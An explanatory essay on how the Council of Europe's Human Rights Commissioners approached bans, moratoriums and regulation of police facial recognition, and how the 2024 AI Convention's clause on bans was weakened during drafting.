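# The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights on AI bans and facial recognition

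## The Commissioner's office and the question of banning AI uses

The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights is an independent official, based in Strasbourg, who advises 46 European states on protecting human rights. Dunja Mijatović, a Bosnian expert on media law, held the office from 2018 to 2024, and Michael O'Flaherty has held it since. Both have taken public positions on facial recognition, which police can use to identify people by their faces, and on the treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024. The Commissioner has no power to ban a use of AI and must persuade someone who does, so the office's influence depends largely on how it words its requests.

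### An adviser to 46 states

Newcomers often mistake the Council of Europe for part of the European Union (EU), and the organisation keeps a web page about the confusion, *Do not get confused*. The Council of Europe was founded in 1949 and has 46 member countries, including all 27 members of the EU. The similarly named "European Council" is an EU institution. The EU's court, the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg, deals with EU law. The Council of Europe's court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, makes the final rulings on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that every Council of Europe member has ratified, and its judgments bind the state concerned. The Commissioner for Human Rights is part of the Council of Europe and is not a member of the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose members are also called commissioners.

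Heads of state and government launched the idea of the Commissioner's office at a summit in October 1997. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers, created it on 7 May 1999 through the twelve-article Resolution (99) 50 (Council of Europe, 1999). The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from the national parliaments, elects the Commissioner from three candidates the ministers put forward. A Commissioner can serve only one six-year term, which removes one reason to please governments.

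Under the resolution, the Commissioner promotes human rights, points out shortcomings in national law and practice, and may contact any member government directly. Governments' duties are largely limited to facilitating the Commissioner's travel and contacts and answering requests for information in good time. The Commissioner is a "non-judicial institution" and helps states correct their shortcomings only "with their agreement". Article 8 lets the Commissioner issue "recommendations, opinions and reports", but no article obliges a government to follow them. The Commissioner also may not take up individual complaints. If police stopped someone because of a false facial recognition match, that person could send the Commissioner an account of it. The Commissioner could use the account in wider work on the subject but could not rule on the case.

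On its page about the mandate, the Council of Europe divides the Commissioner's work into country visits, thematic advice and awareness-raising. During a visit, the Commissioner meets ministers, judges, campaigners and national human rights institutions, and goes to places such as prisons and centres for asylum seekers. A report or a letter to the authorities may follow. Thematic advice usually goes to all member states at once. The Council of Europe sets no limit on its subjects, which is why the office, created in 1999, has been able to publish on AI. Commissioners also publish memoranda, which tend to be narrower than country reports, and public statements, which can appear within days of an event.

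The Commissioner comes closest to having legal force through the Strasbourg court. The Council of Europe's *Commissioner for Human Rights*, an overview of the office, includes two relevant powers: the Commissioner can intervene as a third party in a case, and can write to the Committee of Ministers while it supervises whether a state has carried out a judgment. The judges still decide the case, and if they accept the Commissioner's argument, it binds the state only as part of the court's reasoning.

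### From a face to a match

*Facial recognition technology* (2019), from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which O'Flaherty then directed, explains how facial recognition works. The software first finds a face in an image, then measures its features and turns the measurements into a set of numbers called a biometric template. It compares this template with one or more stored templates and gives each comparison a score for how likely it is that the two images show the same person. Because the score is a likelihood rather than a yes or no, someone has to choose a threshold, and the system reports a match for any score above it.

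At an automated passport gate, the software compares the passport photograph with a picture the gate takes on the spot. Specialists call this verification, or one-to-one matching, and it needs no central database. Identification is harder, because the software must compare one face with many stored faces to find out whose it is. When police search a crowd, the stored faces form a watchlist of people they are looking for, and almost no one who walks past the camera is on it.

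A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more wanted people, and a lower one does the reverse. In large crowds, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. In FRA's example, a system with a false positive rate of 1 per cent scans 100,000 people and wrongly flags 1,000 of them. If 20 people on the watchlist also walk past and the system catches them all, the police get 1,020 alerts, of which about one in fifty is correct.

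The accuracy of facial recognition depends as much on conditions as on the software. Simone Kuhlmann, in a chapter of Matulionyte and Zalnieriute's *Facial Recognition Technology across the Globe* (2024), collected results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One-to-one checks on clear pictures were up to 99.97 per cent accurate. The best system reached 94.4 per cent on passengers at boarding gates. Leading algorithms scored between 36 and 87 per cent on people walking through a sports venue, depending on the position of the cameras. These tests are old and newer software will do better, but light, distance and angle still limit how well a camera can capture a passing face. In 2019 FRA also reported higher error rates for women and people of colour, and noted that testers rarely look at how well the software works on people with disabilities.

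Police can use facial recognition live, as people pass a camera, or retrospectively, on recorded images. In the usual retrospective case, investigators take a still of a suspect from a security camera and search a database of known faces. Kuhlmann considers this a rather limited intrusion, because the suspect's own conduct prompted the search. Live use scans everyone within range without any reason to suspect them, and Kuhlmann classes it as indiscriminate mass surveillance. Retrospective use can also be more intrusive than the usual case, because police can use recorded footage of a demonstration to identify who attended, or follow one person across many recordings.

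### The test for private life and assembly

The European Convention on Human Rights has no specific rule about cameras or software, so its general rights apply, above all Article 8, on private life, and Article 11, on peaceful assembly. A state may interfere with these rights only if the interference meets all three conditions: it has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to that aim.

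One police scheme has already failed because it lacked an adequate basis in law. In September 2019 a British court upheld South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition, but the Court of Appeal later overturned that ruling. Kuhlmann recounts that the code the police relied on did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras, which left individual officers too much discretion. The result is fairly narrow, since better rules could fix this defect.

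States can usually show a legitimate aim, since Article 8 itself lists public safety and the prevention of crime, so most of the argument is about proportionality. Kuhlmann, who works largely from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, treats several features of a system as decisive. An intrusion is milder if the software deletes a face as soon as it finds no match, and much more serious if the authorities store faces with the time and place. Secrecy makes it worse, because people can neither avoid the camera nor challenge it in court. The EU's Court of Justice has reasoned similarly about telephone records. It has rejected blanket retention of traffic and location data, even for fighting serious crime, but has accepted collection that the law limits to certain people, periods or places, such as stations and airports. By that reasoning, a camera at one station for one week might be proportionate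 where a citywide network would not be.

Inaccuracy is a weaker legal argument for a ban than one might expect, although critics often put it first. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted both fingerprints in passports and the automated screening of air passengers despite considerable error rates, and in the passenger case it relied on human checks of the results. Kuhlmann doubts that these checks are much of a safeguard. Still, opponents of live facial recognition have a stronger argument in the number of innocent people scanned than in the number misidentified, and better software will not weaken that argument.

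Lawyers disagree about whether a scan in the street affects private life at all. Kuhlmann argues that nobody can expect privacy in a public square, so a scan that only identifies people and leaves no lasting record need not interfere with it. FRA stressed that people cannot change their faces, cannot easily hide them, and usually cannot avoid cameras in public. Kuhlmann's own comparison with ordinary video surveillance supports FRA's position, because facial recognition links the footage to a particular person and to whatever the authorities already know about that person, which a passer-by could not learn from a glance.

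Facial recognition can harm freedom of assembly, protected by Article 11, even when it identifies people correctly. People who expect the police to identify them may stay away from a protest, which lawyers call a chilling effect. FRA raised the problem in 2019, and O'Flaherty later encountered it as Commissioner in Hungary's law on assemblies.

### One camera under four rules

Suppose the police want to put a camera over the entrance to a railway station and compare every passing face with a watchlist of people wanted for violent crimes.

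Under a ban on live facial recognition in public places, the police may not use it, however accurate the software and however short the watchlist. San Francisco banned the technology in 2019. A moratorium forbids its use temporarily, perhaps until parliament has passed a law or researchers have finished a study, and after that the police may switch the camera on. A conditional prohibition applies to each system separately. The authorities hold each camera to a stated standard, for instance through a human rights impact assessment (a documented review, before and during use, of how a system may affect people's rights). The police must take down a camera that fails, but one that passes at the next station can stay. Under strict regulation, the police may use the camera, but a judge might have to approve the watchlist, the software would have to delete every face that does not match, and an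 outside body would audit the records.

A ban, a moratorium and a failed test can each leave a camera switched off, but they differ in what it would take to turn it on. Conditional prohibitions also vary. A legislator can let a system run until it fails the test or keep it off until it passes, and the second kind is much closer to a ban.

European bodies combine bans, moratoriums and regulation. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on Facial Recognition* (2021), which come from the committee that oversees its data protection treaty, Convention 108, and not from the Commissioner, use all three. They call for a democratic debate on live use in places open to the public, and for "the possibility of a moratorium pending complete analysis". They would prohibit using the software solely to determine someone's skin colour, beliefs, sex or health, unless the law provides safeguards against discrimination.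 They also oppose any link between emotion recognition and hiring, insurance or education, and the use of facial recognition by private companies in places such as shopping malls. For the police they propose strict regulation, with legal criteria for watchlists and a duty to show that the place and time of each live deployment make it strictly necessary. The guidelines therefore seek to ban some uses of facial recognition but allow others under conditions.

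### The treaty and the two terms of office

The AI Convention, the Council of Europe's framework treaty on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, took about two years to negotiate. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*, the Committee of Ministers approved a Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) in 2021 to draft the text, and the CAI first met in April 2022 and finalised the draft in March 2024. Each member state had one vote. The Commissioner could send representatives to the meetings, but they could not vote. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Japan, also took part, according to the official announcement reproduced in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group.

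The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024, including a clause under which parties assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, where Eunews (2024) counted ten first signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. It enters into force only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and no other ratification. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, all three of the required member-state ratifications were still missing.

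Mijatović was Commissioner from 1 April 2018 to 31 March 2024 and issued recommendations on AI in 2019 and 2023. O'Flaherty's six-year term began on 1 April 2024. The CAI did all its drafting during Mijatović's term. When O'Flaherty took office, the text was finished but the ministers had not yet adopted it.

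## Mijatović's recommendations of 2019 and 2023

On 3 July 2018, three months into her term, Mijatović published a comment called *Safeguarding human rights in the era of artificial intelligence*. Most of it concerns biased algorithms and automatic content filters, with one paragraph on facial recognition. She accepted that facial recognition could be "a powerful tool" for finding suspected terrorists but warned that it could turn into "a weapon to control people", since governments could now easily watch someone all the time. She thought it put privacy, freedom of assembly, freedom of movement and press freedom at risk. She called for "strict regulations" on AI in general and did not mention a ban. Her two later recommendations took roughly the same approach, although they contain more prohibitions than the word "regulation" suggests.

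### The ten steps of 2019

On 14 May 2019 Mijatović published *Unboxing artificial intelligence*, a ten-step recommendation to the member states. Six steps cover human rights impact assessments, public consultations, human rights standards in the private sector, transparency, independent oversight, and equality. The other four cover data protection, freedom of expression and assembly (together with the right to work), remedies, and public understanding of AI.

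Mijatović discusses facial recognition under freedom of assembly, although a lawyer might have looked for it under privacy. This placement draws attention to the chilling effect on protest. She asked states to have the technology "strictly regulated", with legislation that sets clear limits on its use, and to be open with the public. Two days later, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on the legal position of civil society groups, put assembly in its headline, *AI systems should respect freedom of assembly and association* (2019).

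Two other steps are relevant to police cameras. In the step on data protection, Mijatović asked for safeguards for biometric data, which includes face templates. In the one on equality, she asked for independent auditors to examine police systems before the police use them, to check whether the systems in effect single out particular groups.

The prohibitions are all conditional. An authority that finds a real risk to human rights in a system it already uses should suspend the system until safeguards are in place. If no safeguard can meaningfully reduce the risk, the authority should not use the system. Police may not use a system if the audit shows discriminatory effects. Mijatović wrote these rules for AI in general, but they plainly apply to facial recognition. The rules are stricter for new systems than for existing ones, because an authority has to complete the impact assessment before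 it acquires or deploys a system, but can keep using one it already has until someone finds a risk.

### An invented example: cameras at a march

Suppose police expect 50,000 people at a march and want live facial recognition cameras along the route, with a watchlist of 10 people who will be in the crowd. The system finds 90 per cent of the listed people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It raises about 9 correct alerts (90 per cent of 10), missing one listed person, and about 50 false ones (0.1 per cent of 49,990). Roughly 15 per cent of the alerts are correct.

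A plan to use facial recognition should not go ahead in a country that has no law setting clear limits on the technology. General police powers would not meet Mijatović's standard.

If the law exists, the police next need an impact assessment, and Mijatović also wanted a public consultation at this stage. Some of the risks are fairly easy to deal with. An officer can compare the two pictures before anyone stops a marcher, the software can delete faces that do not match, and the police can raise the threshold and accept that they will miss more of the ten. None of this helps a person who is deciding whether to attend and cannot check what the police delete. The police must drop the plan if the assessors conclude that they cannot meaningfully reduce this deterrent effect, but the plan goes ahead if they decide that warning signs and quick deletion are enough.

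The independent audit is more predictable. If 30 of the 50 false alerts fall on an ethnic minority that makes up a fifth of the crowd, its members face a false alert rate of 0.3 per cent, against 0.05 per cent for everyone else. An auditor would identify that sixfold difference as a discriminatory effect, and the police may not use that system. They could, however, buy another one whose errors fall evenly across groups and try again.

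Mijatović's conditions therefore work best against harms that an auditor can count, such as false alerts by group. The most important objection at a march is that facial recognition keeps people at home, and those people are hard to count, so the result of the assessment depends on who carries it out and how cautious they are.

### Four years later

In May 2023 Mijatović published *Human rights by design*, a follow-up that reviews what states had done since 2019. To prepare it, she met 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights institutions, equality bodies and ombudsman offices. She found that states had acted on some of her recommendations, but not consistently, and that public authorities tended to step in too late and move too slowly. She suspected that some were waiting for the EU and the Council of Europe to finish negotiating new AI rules, and reminded them that their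 existing duties applied in the meantime.

Her 2019 scheme relied heavily on impact assessments, but most of the assessment frameworks she found were voluntary exercises for companies. Many governments limited the duty to particular industries or rights, or measured systems against loose ethical principles instead of human rights law. In 2022 the Netherlands became the first member state to require human rights impact assessments from public institutions that use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Mijatović also found no sign that any member state had consulted the public about buying or deploying a specific AI system. In most of Europe, the police in the example could therefore have gone ahead without the full assessment that was meant to stop them.

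Mijatović responded by recommending stricter conditions. Assessments should be mandatory, open to the public, and carried out before and after deployment. An authority should not buy or use a system if the supplier withholds the information needed to assess it. Authorities should also explain why they chose to automate and publish how many false positives and false negatives they expect. The police in the example would have to announce before the march that they expected to flag about fifty people wrongly and miss one of the ten they were looking for, which would at least give the public and the courts specific figures to dispute.

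Mijatović also wanted stronger oversight of AI. Governments had mostly left it to their data protection authorities, which can impose fines but, in her view, rarely have the knowledge or mandate to deal with human rights as a whole. She asked states to give courts, regulators and national human rights structures the power to prevent further harm, including through "moratoriums on further use", the deletion of datasets and the destruction of systems built on unlawful data processing.

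This is her strongest language on AI in either recommendation, but she did not call for a moratorium on facial recognition. She wanted other bodies to have the power to impose one, case by case. In the chapter on oversight, she tied the power to suspend a system to "established human rights violations", which is rather late, because the independent supervisor might have to wait for a violation before acting. In 2019 she had told authorities to suspend their own systems as soon as they found a real risk.

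### Two British cases

Facial recognition appears in the 2023 follow-up only in the chapter on remedies, where Mijatović cites two cases from the United Kingdom. One is the Court of Appeal's 2020 judgment against South Wales Police (*Bridges*). The vagueness of the rules decided the case, but Mijatović also drew attention to the finding that the police had not properly assessed the system's effects on data protection and equality. This finding supports her method, because it shows that a court can hold a missing or poor assessment against the police. However, British law already required those two assessments, and a court elsewhere could not enforce a broader one based only on a Commissioner's recommendation.

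The other case is now a weaker example. In May 2022 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined the American company Clearview AI £7.5 million. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), Clearview had collected images of UK residents from websites and social media and put them into a database that customers could search by face. Mijatović cited the fine, and the ICO's order to delete UK residents' data, as an example of redress by a non-judicial body.

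Clearview won its appeal in October 2023, five months after she published. The First-tier Tribunal held that UK data protection law reached the company geographically but did not cover this kind of activity, so the regulator had no jurisdiction, according to *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* by the barristers' chambers 11KBW. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal set that ruling aside in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) and sent the case back to the lower tribunal. The law firm RPC notes in *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection law* (2026) that the judges settled only jurisdiction and did not decide whether the fine should stand. Clearview got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal on 19 December 2025, which was still the latest step in March 2026, according to *The extra-territorial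 reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) by the law firm Ashfords.

Nearly four years after the fine, no tribunal had decided whether Clearview broke the law. The case supports Mijatović's 2023 complaint that remedies for AI harms take years. It also suggests that a power to delete datasets or destroy systems may achieve little for a long time if the company has the money to litigate.

### A moratorium on spyware

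In *Highly intrusive spyware threatens the essence of human rights*, a comment of 27 January 2023, Mijatović called on states to impose a "strict moratorium" on the export, sale, transfer and use of another surveillance technology, spyware such as Pegasus. Pegasus gives its operator access to everything on a phone, including the microphone and camera, without the owner having to click on anything.

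She reached this position by applying the usual human rights test. A surveillance law must specify whom the authorities may watch, for which offences and for how long. Because Pegasus also exposes everyone around the target, she found it "virtually unimaginable" that its use could meet the European Court's legal conditions. She also found it difficult to imagine a case in which its use would be proportionate. She had evidence of widespread abuse too, since journalists had reported a leak of more than 50,000 phone numbers of possible targets, many belonging to journalists, opposition leaders and human rights defenders.

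Mijatović asked for a moratorium together with a law on modern surveillance technology, although her reasoning might have supported a permanent ban. Her request leaves open whether some future use could be lawful.

Part of the argument also applies to live facial recognition, which scans large numbers of people who are not targets. The comparison is limited because a street camera collects much less information about each person than a program inside their phone, and the police can put up a sign next to it. Mijatović never explained in her recommendations why she treated the two technologies differently. One reason may be that, as her 2018 comment suggests, she thought facial recognition had a legitimate police use, while she could hardly imagine a lawful one for Pegasus.

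### The stronger calls of 2021

Between her two recommendations, three other bodies took positions on facial recognition, and each went further than she did in at least one respect. In January 2021 the Council of Europe's own data protection committee issued the guidelines that raised the possibility of a moratorium on live use. The committee's rules were also more detailed than hers. According to the press release, *Facial recognition: strict regulation is needed to prevent human rights violations*, police could use live facial recognition covertly only to prevent "imminent and substantial risks to public security" that they had documented in advance. The guidelines also cover the practice at the centre of the Clearview case, turning photographs posted online into biometric templates. Under the guidelines, the fact that a photograph is online does not by itself make this lawful.

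In June 2021 the EU's data protection bodies went much further in *Joint Opinion 5/2021*, their comments on the draft AI Act. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". The ban would cover faces, voices and the way people walk, and would apply to private companies as well as the police.

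They argued that a station camera processes the faces of a huge number of travellers to identify a few, that these travellers cannot be properly informed, and that they lose their expectation of being anonymous in public. These objections have little to do with accuracy. They also denied that identifying people later is necessarily less intrusive, again because of its effect on protest. In the accompanying press release, *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), the heads of the two bodies called a ban "the necessary starting point".

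In the September 2021 report *The right to privacy in the digital age*, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights asked states to impose a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until the authorities could show that they complied with data protection standards and that the systems had no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. The report also recommends banning any AI application that cannot operate in line with human rights law. It cites Mijatović's 2019 recommendation in its footnotes on oversight and impact assessments.

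For the invented march, the practical difference between Mijatović and the High Commissioner is smaller than their wording suggests. Both would keep new cameras off until someone had assessed them. The High Commissioner would also switch off cameras already in use across the country until the authorities proved their case for turning them on again, while Mijatović would let an existing system run until someone found a real risk. The EU bodies would ban the cameras whatever the police could prove. All three documents were available to Mijatović when she published her 2023 follow-up, and she adopted neither the general ban nor the general moratorium. She did not ask for criteria for "identifying and banning unacceptable risks" until her later statement on the AI Convention, published by the Council of Europe.

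### Does regulation legitimise mass facial recognition?

Supporters of a ban argue that a law regulating mass facial recognition, however strict, makes it a normal police method. *Bridges* gives this argument some support, because a parliament that responds to the ruling with precise rules on watchlists restrains the police but also gives them the legal basis they lacked. The EDPB and EDPS saw a similar danger in the draft AI Act's "high-risk" class and wanted legislators to dispel the impression that systems in that class are acceptable in principle.

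Exceptions are a related worry. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, complained in *EU privacy regulators and Parliament demand AI and biometrics red lines* that the European Commission had attached so many caveats to its proposed prohibition on police use that it could "scarcely be called a prohibition". The EU bodies explained that if police may scan crowds for people suspected of serious crimes, a large city will nearly always have enough suspects to justify keeping the cameras on.

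Defenders of regulation can reply that a ban on live cameras would still let police search recorded footage, keep faces for years or put minor offenders on a watchlist, and would still let companies build databases from online photographs. Limiting these practices requires detailed rules. The EU bodies' ban is broad enough to cover some of them, but a broader ban is also harder to get through a parliament. Regulation can also include prohibitions. The High Commissioner noted that tests of necessity and proportionality can lead to the conclusion that "certain measures must not be taken".

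The reply is convincing for ordinary retrospective searches, where the law can control which database investigators search and who checks the result. It is much weaker for live cameras at a march, because even with a short watchlist and instant deletion, the police would still scan 49,990 people to look for ten.

Mijatović's own findings of 2023 also weaken the case for her approach. A conditional prohibition has no effect if nobody carries out the assessment, and she found that most governments had not made it compulsory. A ban needs enforcement too, but an inspector only has to establish that the police are using facial recognition, not weigh its effects on thousands of people. Legislators could get much of the same benefit with a rule that keeps every live system off until an independent body approves it. Mijatović came close to this with the audit of police systems, where an outside finding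 of discrimination is decisive, but she did not let an outside body veto a system because it deters protest.

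## The AI Convention in 2024: what Mijatović asked for and what states adopted

Mijatović published her statement on the AI Convention on 13 March 2024, eighteen days before her term ended and one day before the CAI closed its last plenary meeting. She wrote in it that she was reiterating her position. *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Icelandic politician Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir for the Parliamentary Assembly, gives the statement's date.

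In the statement, Mijatović wanted the treaty to impose "unambiguous obligations" on states and to require them to create a legal framework that protects people from violations by companies as well as public authorities. She said any exemption should have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society, which is largely the test that the European Convention on Human Rights applies to interference with private life. She called it essential for the treaty to set "clear criteria for identifying and banning unacceptable risks", and wanted these to apply "across states parties". She also asked for people to have an effective remedy, including the right to have a human review automated decisions.

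Mijatović did not name facial recognition or any other use of AI. The criteria might have banned live facial recognition in public places or allowed it, depending on how states worded them. Her demand still went beyond her 2019 and 2023 recommendations, which left national bodies to decide about each system, because common criteria would have held every government to the same standard.

### The ban in the first draft

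An early draft of the treaty included a ban on biometric identification. The first prohibited practice listed in the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted text that the CAI's chair proposed on 30 June 2022, was public authorities' use of AI "using biometrics to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals". Taken literally, this would have stopped the police from using live facial recognition and from searching a database for a face in a still from a security camera. The ban that the EU's data protection bodies had proposed a year earlier covered only publicly accessible spaces, but it would have applied to companies too.

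For other systems, the draft would have required states to adopt a common method of assessing risk, with "clear, concrete and objective criteria". The method was to go in an appendix, which was still blank. States would also have to make it possible to impose a moratorium or ban on any system whose risk was unacceptable and which no other measure could make safe, and to lift it if the risk fell. Mijatović's 2024 demand is much closer to this procedure than to the list of prohibited practices.

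Several governments disliked one or both parts. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan, an observer, called both articles too ambitious and doubted that states could carry them out. Sweden asked why the chair had picked these particular practices, since the draft's commentary described them as just a few examples. Malta objected that the draft would ban using AI for an activity but not the activity itself. That objection is reasonable for social scoring, which officials could do with paper files, but weaker for live facial recognition, because no team of officers could compare every face in a crowd with a watchlist.

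Türkiye wanted more detail on bans and asked the CAI to return to the work of its predecessor committee. In its own comments, Microsoft argued that facial recognition could help the police protect the public if the law set strict safeguards. These included tests for performance gaps between demographic groups and a published policy on where the police use the software. Mijatović set similar conditions in 2019, but she also wanted an independent audit that could stop the police from using a system.

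ICC Sweden's *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2022), an observer's note on the September meeting, says that the treaty might still lead to bans in certain contexts but that nobody had decided how.

### From a ban to an assessment

The list had been dropped by January. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which the chair prepared with the secretariat, contained no prohibited practices and no common criteria. It required states only to provide for "the possibility" of a moratorium or ban where their own competent authority considered it appropriate and necessary. A government could have complied by giving an agency the power to impose either, even if the agency never used it.

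The wording became firmer in July with the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which would have required states to "put in place mechanisms" for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures against uses "considered incompatible" with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The draft did not specify who would decide this, so a court or the treaty's conference of the parties might have had a say. However, this was the chair's proposal, and the committee had not yet discussed it. The clause was unchanged in the next draft, which the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December, but the whole article on risk management was in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on.

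In the final version, Article 16(4), each state "shall assess the need" for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures where "it considers" a use incompatible with those values. Negotiators weakened the clause twice between December and March. They replaced the duty to set up a mechanism with a duty to consider whether one is necessary, and they left each state to judge its own systems.

The 2022 comments show who had doubts about bans, but the drafts do not show which governments asked for the later changes. Much of the negotiation took place in a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty. The civil liberties organisation Statewatch, citing the news site Euractiv, reports in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the United States had asked for a closed group to keep countries' positions private. Statewatch adds that in August 2022 the European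 Commission told EU governments to hold back from the negotiations while the EU was still working on its own AI Act. That may be why Malta and Sweden were the only EU members among the seven Council of Europe states in the compilation.

### Companies, spies and soldiers

Mijatović demanded equal treatment of public and private actors, which was the hardest issue in the negotiations. The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private parties acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each state to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. The state declares whether it will apply the treaty's main chapters to these actors or take "other appropriate measures".

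The December draft still included an option that made no distinction between public and private actors. Ævarsdóttir preferred that option but reports that some negotiating states would not accept it. She would also have accepted an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state declared otherwise. The drafting group produced the present system, which she called "à la carte", at the very end, and observers had no real chance to discuss it.

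She expected every Council of Europe member that ratified the convention to choose full application. Early declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database only partly match this expectation. Norway will apply the main chapters to companies, and the EU will do so through its AI Act, but Ukraine, a Council of Europe member like Norway, has chosen "other appropriate measures".

On exemptions, the final text is further from what Mijatović wanted. Under Article 3(2), states do not have to apply the treaty to activities "related to the protection of" their national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and their democratic institutions. The treaty does not require a government to show that the exemption is necessary or proportionate. One of the December options would have come much closer to her test, because it let states restrict the treaty only where this was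 necessary to protect essential national security interests. Ævarsdóttir also points out that states do not have to report on their use of this exemption, although they do have to report on their treatment of companies. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty altogether.

The exemption for research is narrower. It does not apply where testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so the police could not avoid the treaty by calling cameras on a public street a trial.

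### Article 16(4) in a public square

The treaty would apply if police put live facial recognition cameras on a capital city's main square, because the draft explanatory report, the commentary that accompanied the final text, keeps ordinary law enforcement in scope as long as national security is not at stake. The state would have to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the cameras' risks to human rights, though the treaty leaves states considerable freedom in how they do this. The duty is useful because Mijatović had found in 2023 that such assessments were rarely compulsory.

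Article 16(4) matters only if the state considers the cameras incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. If the government believes that a short watchlist and quick deletion make them acceptable, it has no further duty under the clause. If it considers them incompatible, it must assess whether it needs a ban, but it may decide that a lesser measure is enough, such as requiring a judge to approve each watchlist. A neighbouring state could ban identical cameras, and both would comply with the treaty. Mijatović used the phrase "across states parties" to rule out this divergence.

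The draft explanatory report confirms that each party decides which uses are incompatible, and gives no criteria for prohibited uses or examples of them. The Council of Europe (2024) notes in the official version that the report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The conference of the parties could therefore develop a stricter reading, though its recommendations would not be binding.

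For European governments, Article 16(4) adds little to existing law. A state that concludes its cameras violate the European Convention on Human Rights already has to stop using them. The AI Convention's reporting rules may have more effect. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that, and other governments could then ask why it still uses the cameras.

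The result also depends on who operates the cameras. If an intelligence service runs them to protect national security, the state does not have to apply the treaty to them. If a shopping centre beside the square runs them for its own purposes, shoppers' protection depends on their government's declaration. In Norway the treaty's main chapters would apply to the shopping centre, while in Ukraine the government would choose its own measures.

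### Remedies without a right to human review

States accepted one of the two parts of Mijatović's last demand. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI systems. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI), an observer in the negotiations, welcomed that people would have some possibility of lodging a complaint.

The right to human review disappeared from the text in stages. The drafts of June 2022 and January 2023 included it for decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed, but the July 2023 draft left it out. In December the negotiators put back a mention of the "importance of human review", with "oversight" as an alternative, but by March this was gone too. Article 15 now provides for "effective procedural guarantees", and only where a system significantly affects human rights. The draft explanatory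 report gives human review, before and after a decision, as an example of such a guarantee.

Someone stopped by police because of a false facial recognition match could complain afterwards. A lawyer could cite the convention's explanatory report to argue that an officer should have compared the two pictures before the stop, but no article of the convention gives the person an explicit right to that check.

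### Critics of the text, and the case for flexibility

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) made the same complaint about bans two days before Mijatović. In a statement for the last plenary, the EDPS (2024) objected that the draft had no "red lines" and contained neither clear criteria nor specific examples of prohibited uses, as Ævarsdóttir records. The EDPS also thought the provisions were so general and largely declarative that states would apply the treaty differently. ENNHRI criticised the lack of criteria for bans on 14 March. Amnesty International was more specific in a submission to Ævarsdóttir on 11 April, which asked for red lines against particular practices, including facial recognition in public and predictive policing.

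Ævarsdóttir, writing for the Assembly's legal affairs committee, agreed that Article 16(4) left governments "too much leeway". The committee proposed restoring the duty to set up mechanisms for a moratorium, ban or limitations, in almost the same words as the December draft. It also wanted a necessity test for national security and defence, and a reference to human review. These changes would not have fully met Mijatović's demand, because the committee's clause on bans contained no criteria either. Ævarsdóttir hoped that later instruments, or the conference of the parties, would supply examples of prohibited uses. The ministers adopted the treaty in May without the committee's changes.

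Defenders of the text reply that a global treaty has to suit countries with very different legal systems. The Council of Europe's Secretary General praised the treaty as a global instrument with the right regulatory balance. Ævarsdóttir, despite her criticism, accepted that general wording would make it easier for more states to join. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* says that human rights treaties with stricter provisions tend to get fewer ratifications. Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director who had pushed for a stronger text, pointed out that the committees attached to its conventions on data protection and cybercrime had helped make those conventions global benchmarks.

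Japan's objections in 2022 suggest that a list of bans could have kept some states from signing the treaty. But negotiators could have accommodated reluctant countries without weakening the rules for everyone, as critics of the American position argued in a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. If a provision conflicted with US law, they wrote, the United States could ask for an exception for itself. The opt-out that Ævarsdóttir was ready to accept for companies worked this way, and a similar one for common criteria on bans would have let European states bind themselves more tightly than the United States or Japan. As adopted, the treaty allows only one reservation, for federal states, and builds the flexibility into the obligations themselves.

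### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

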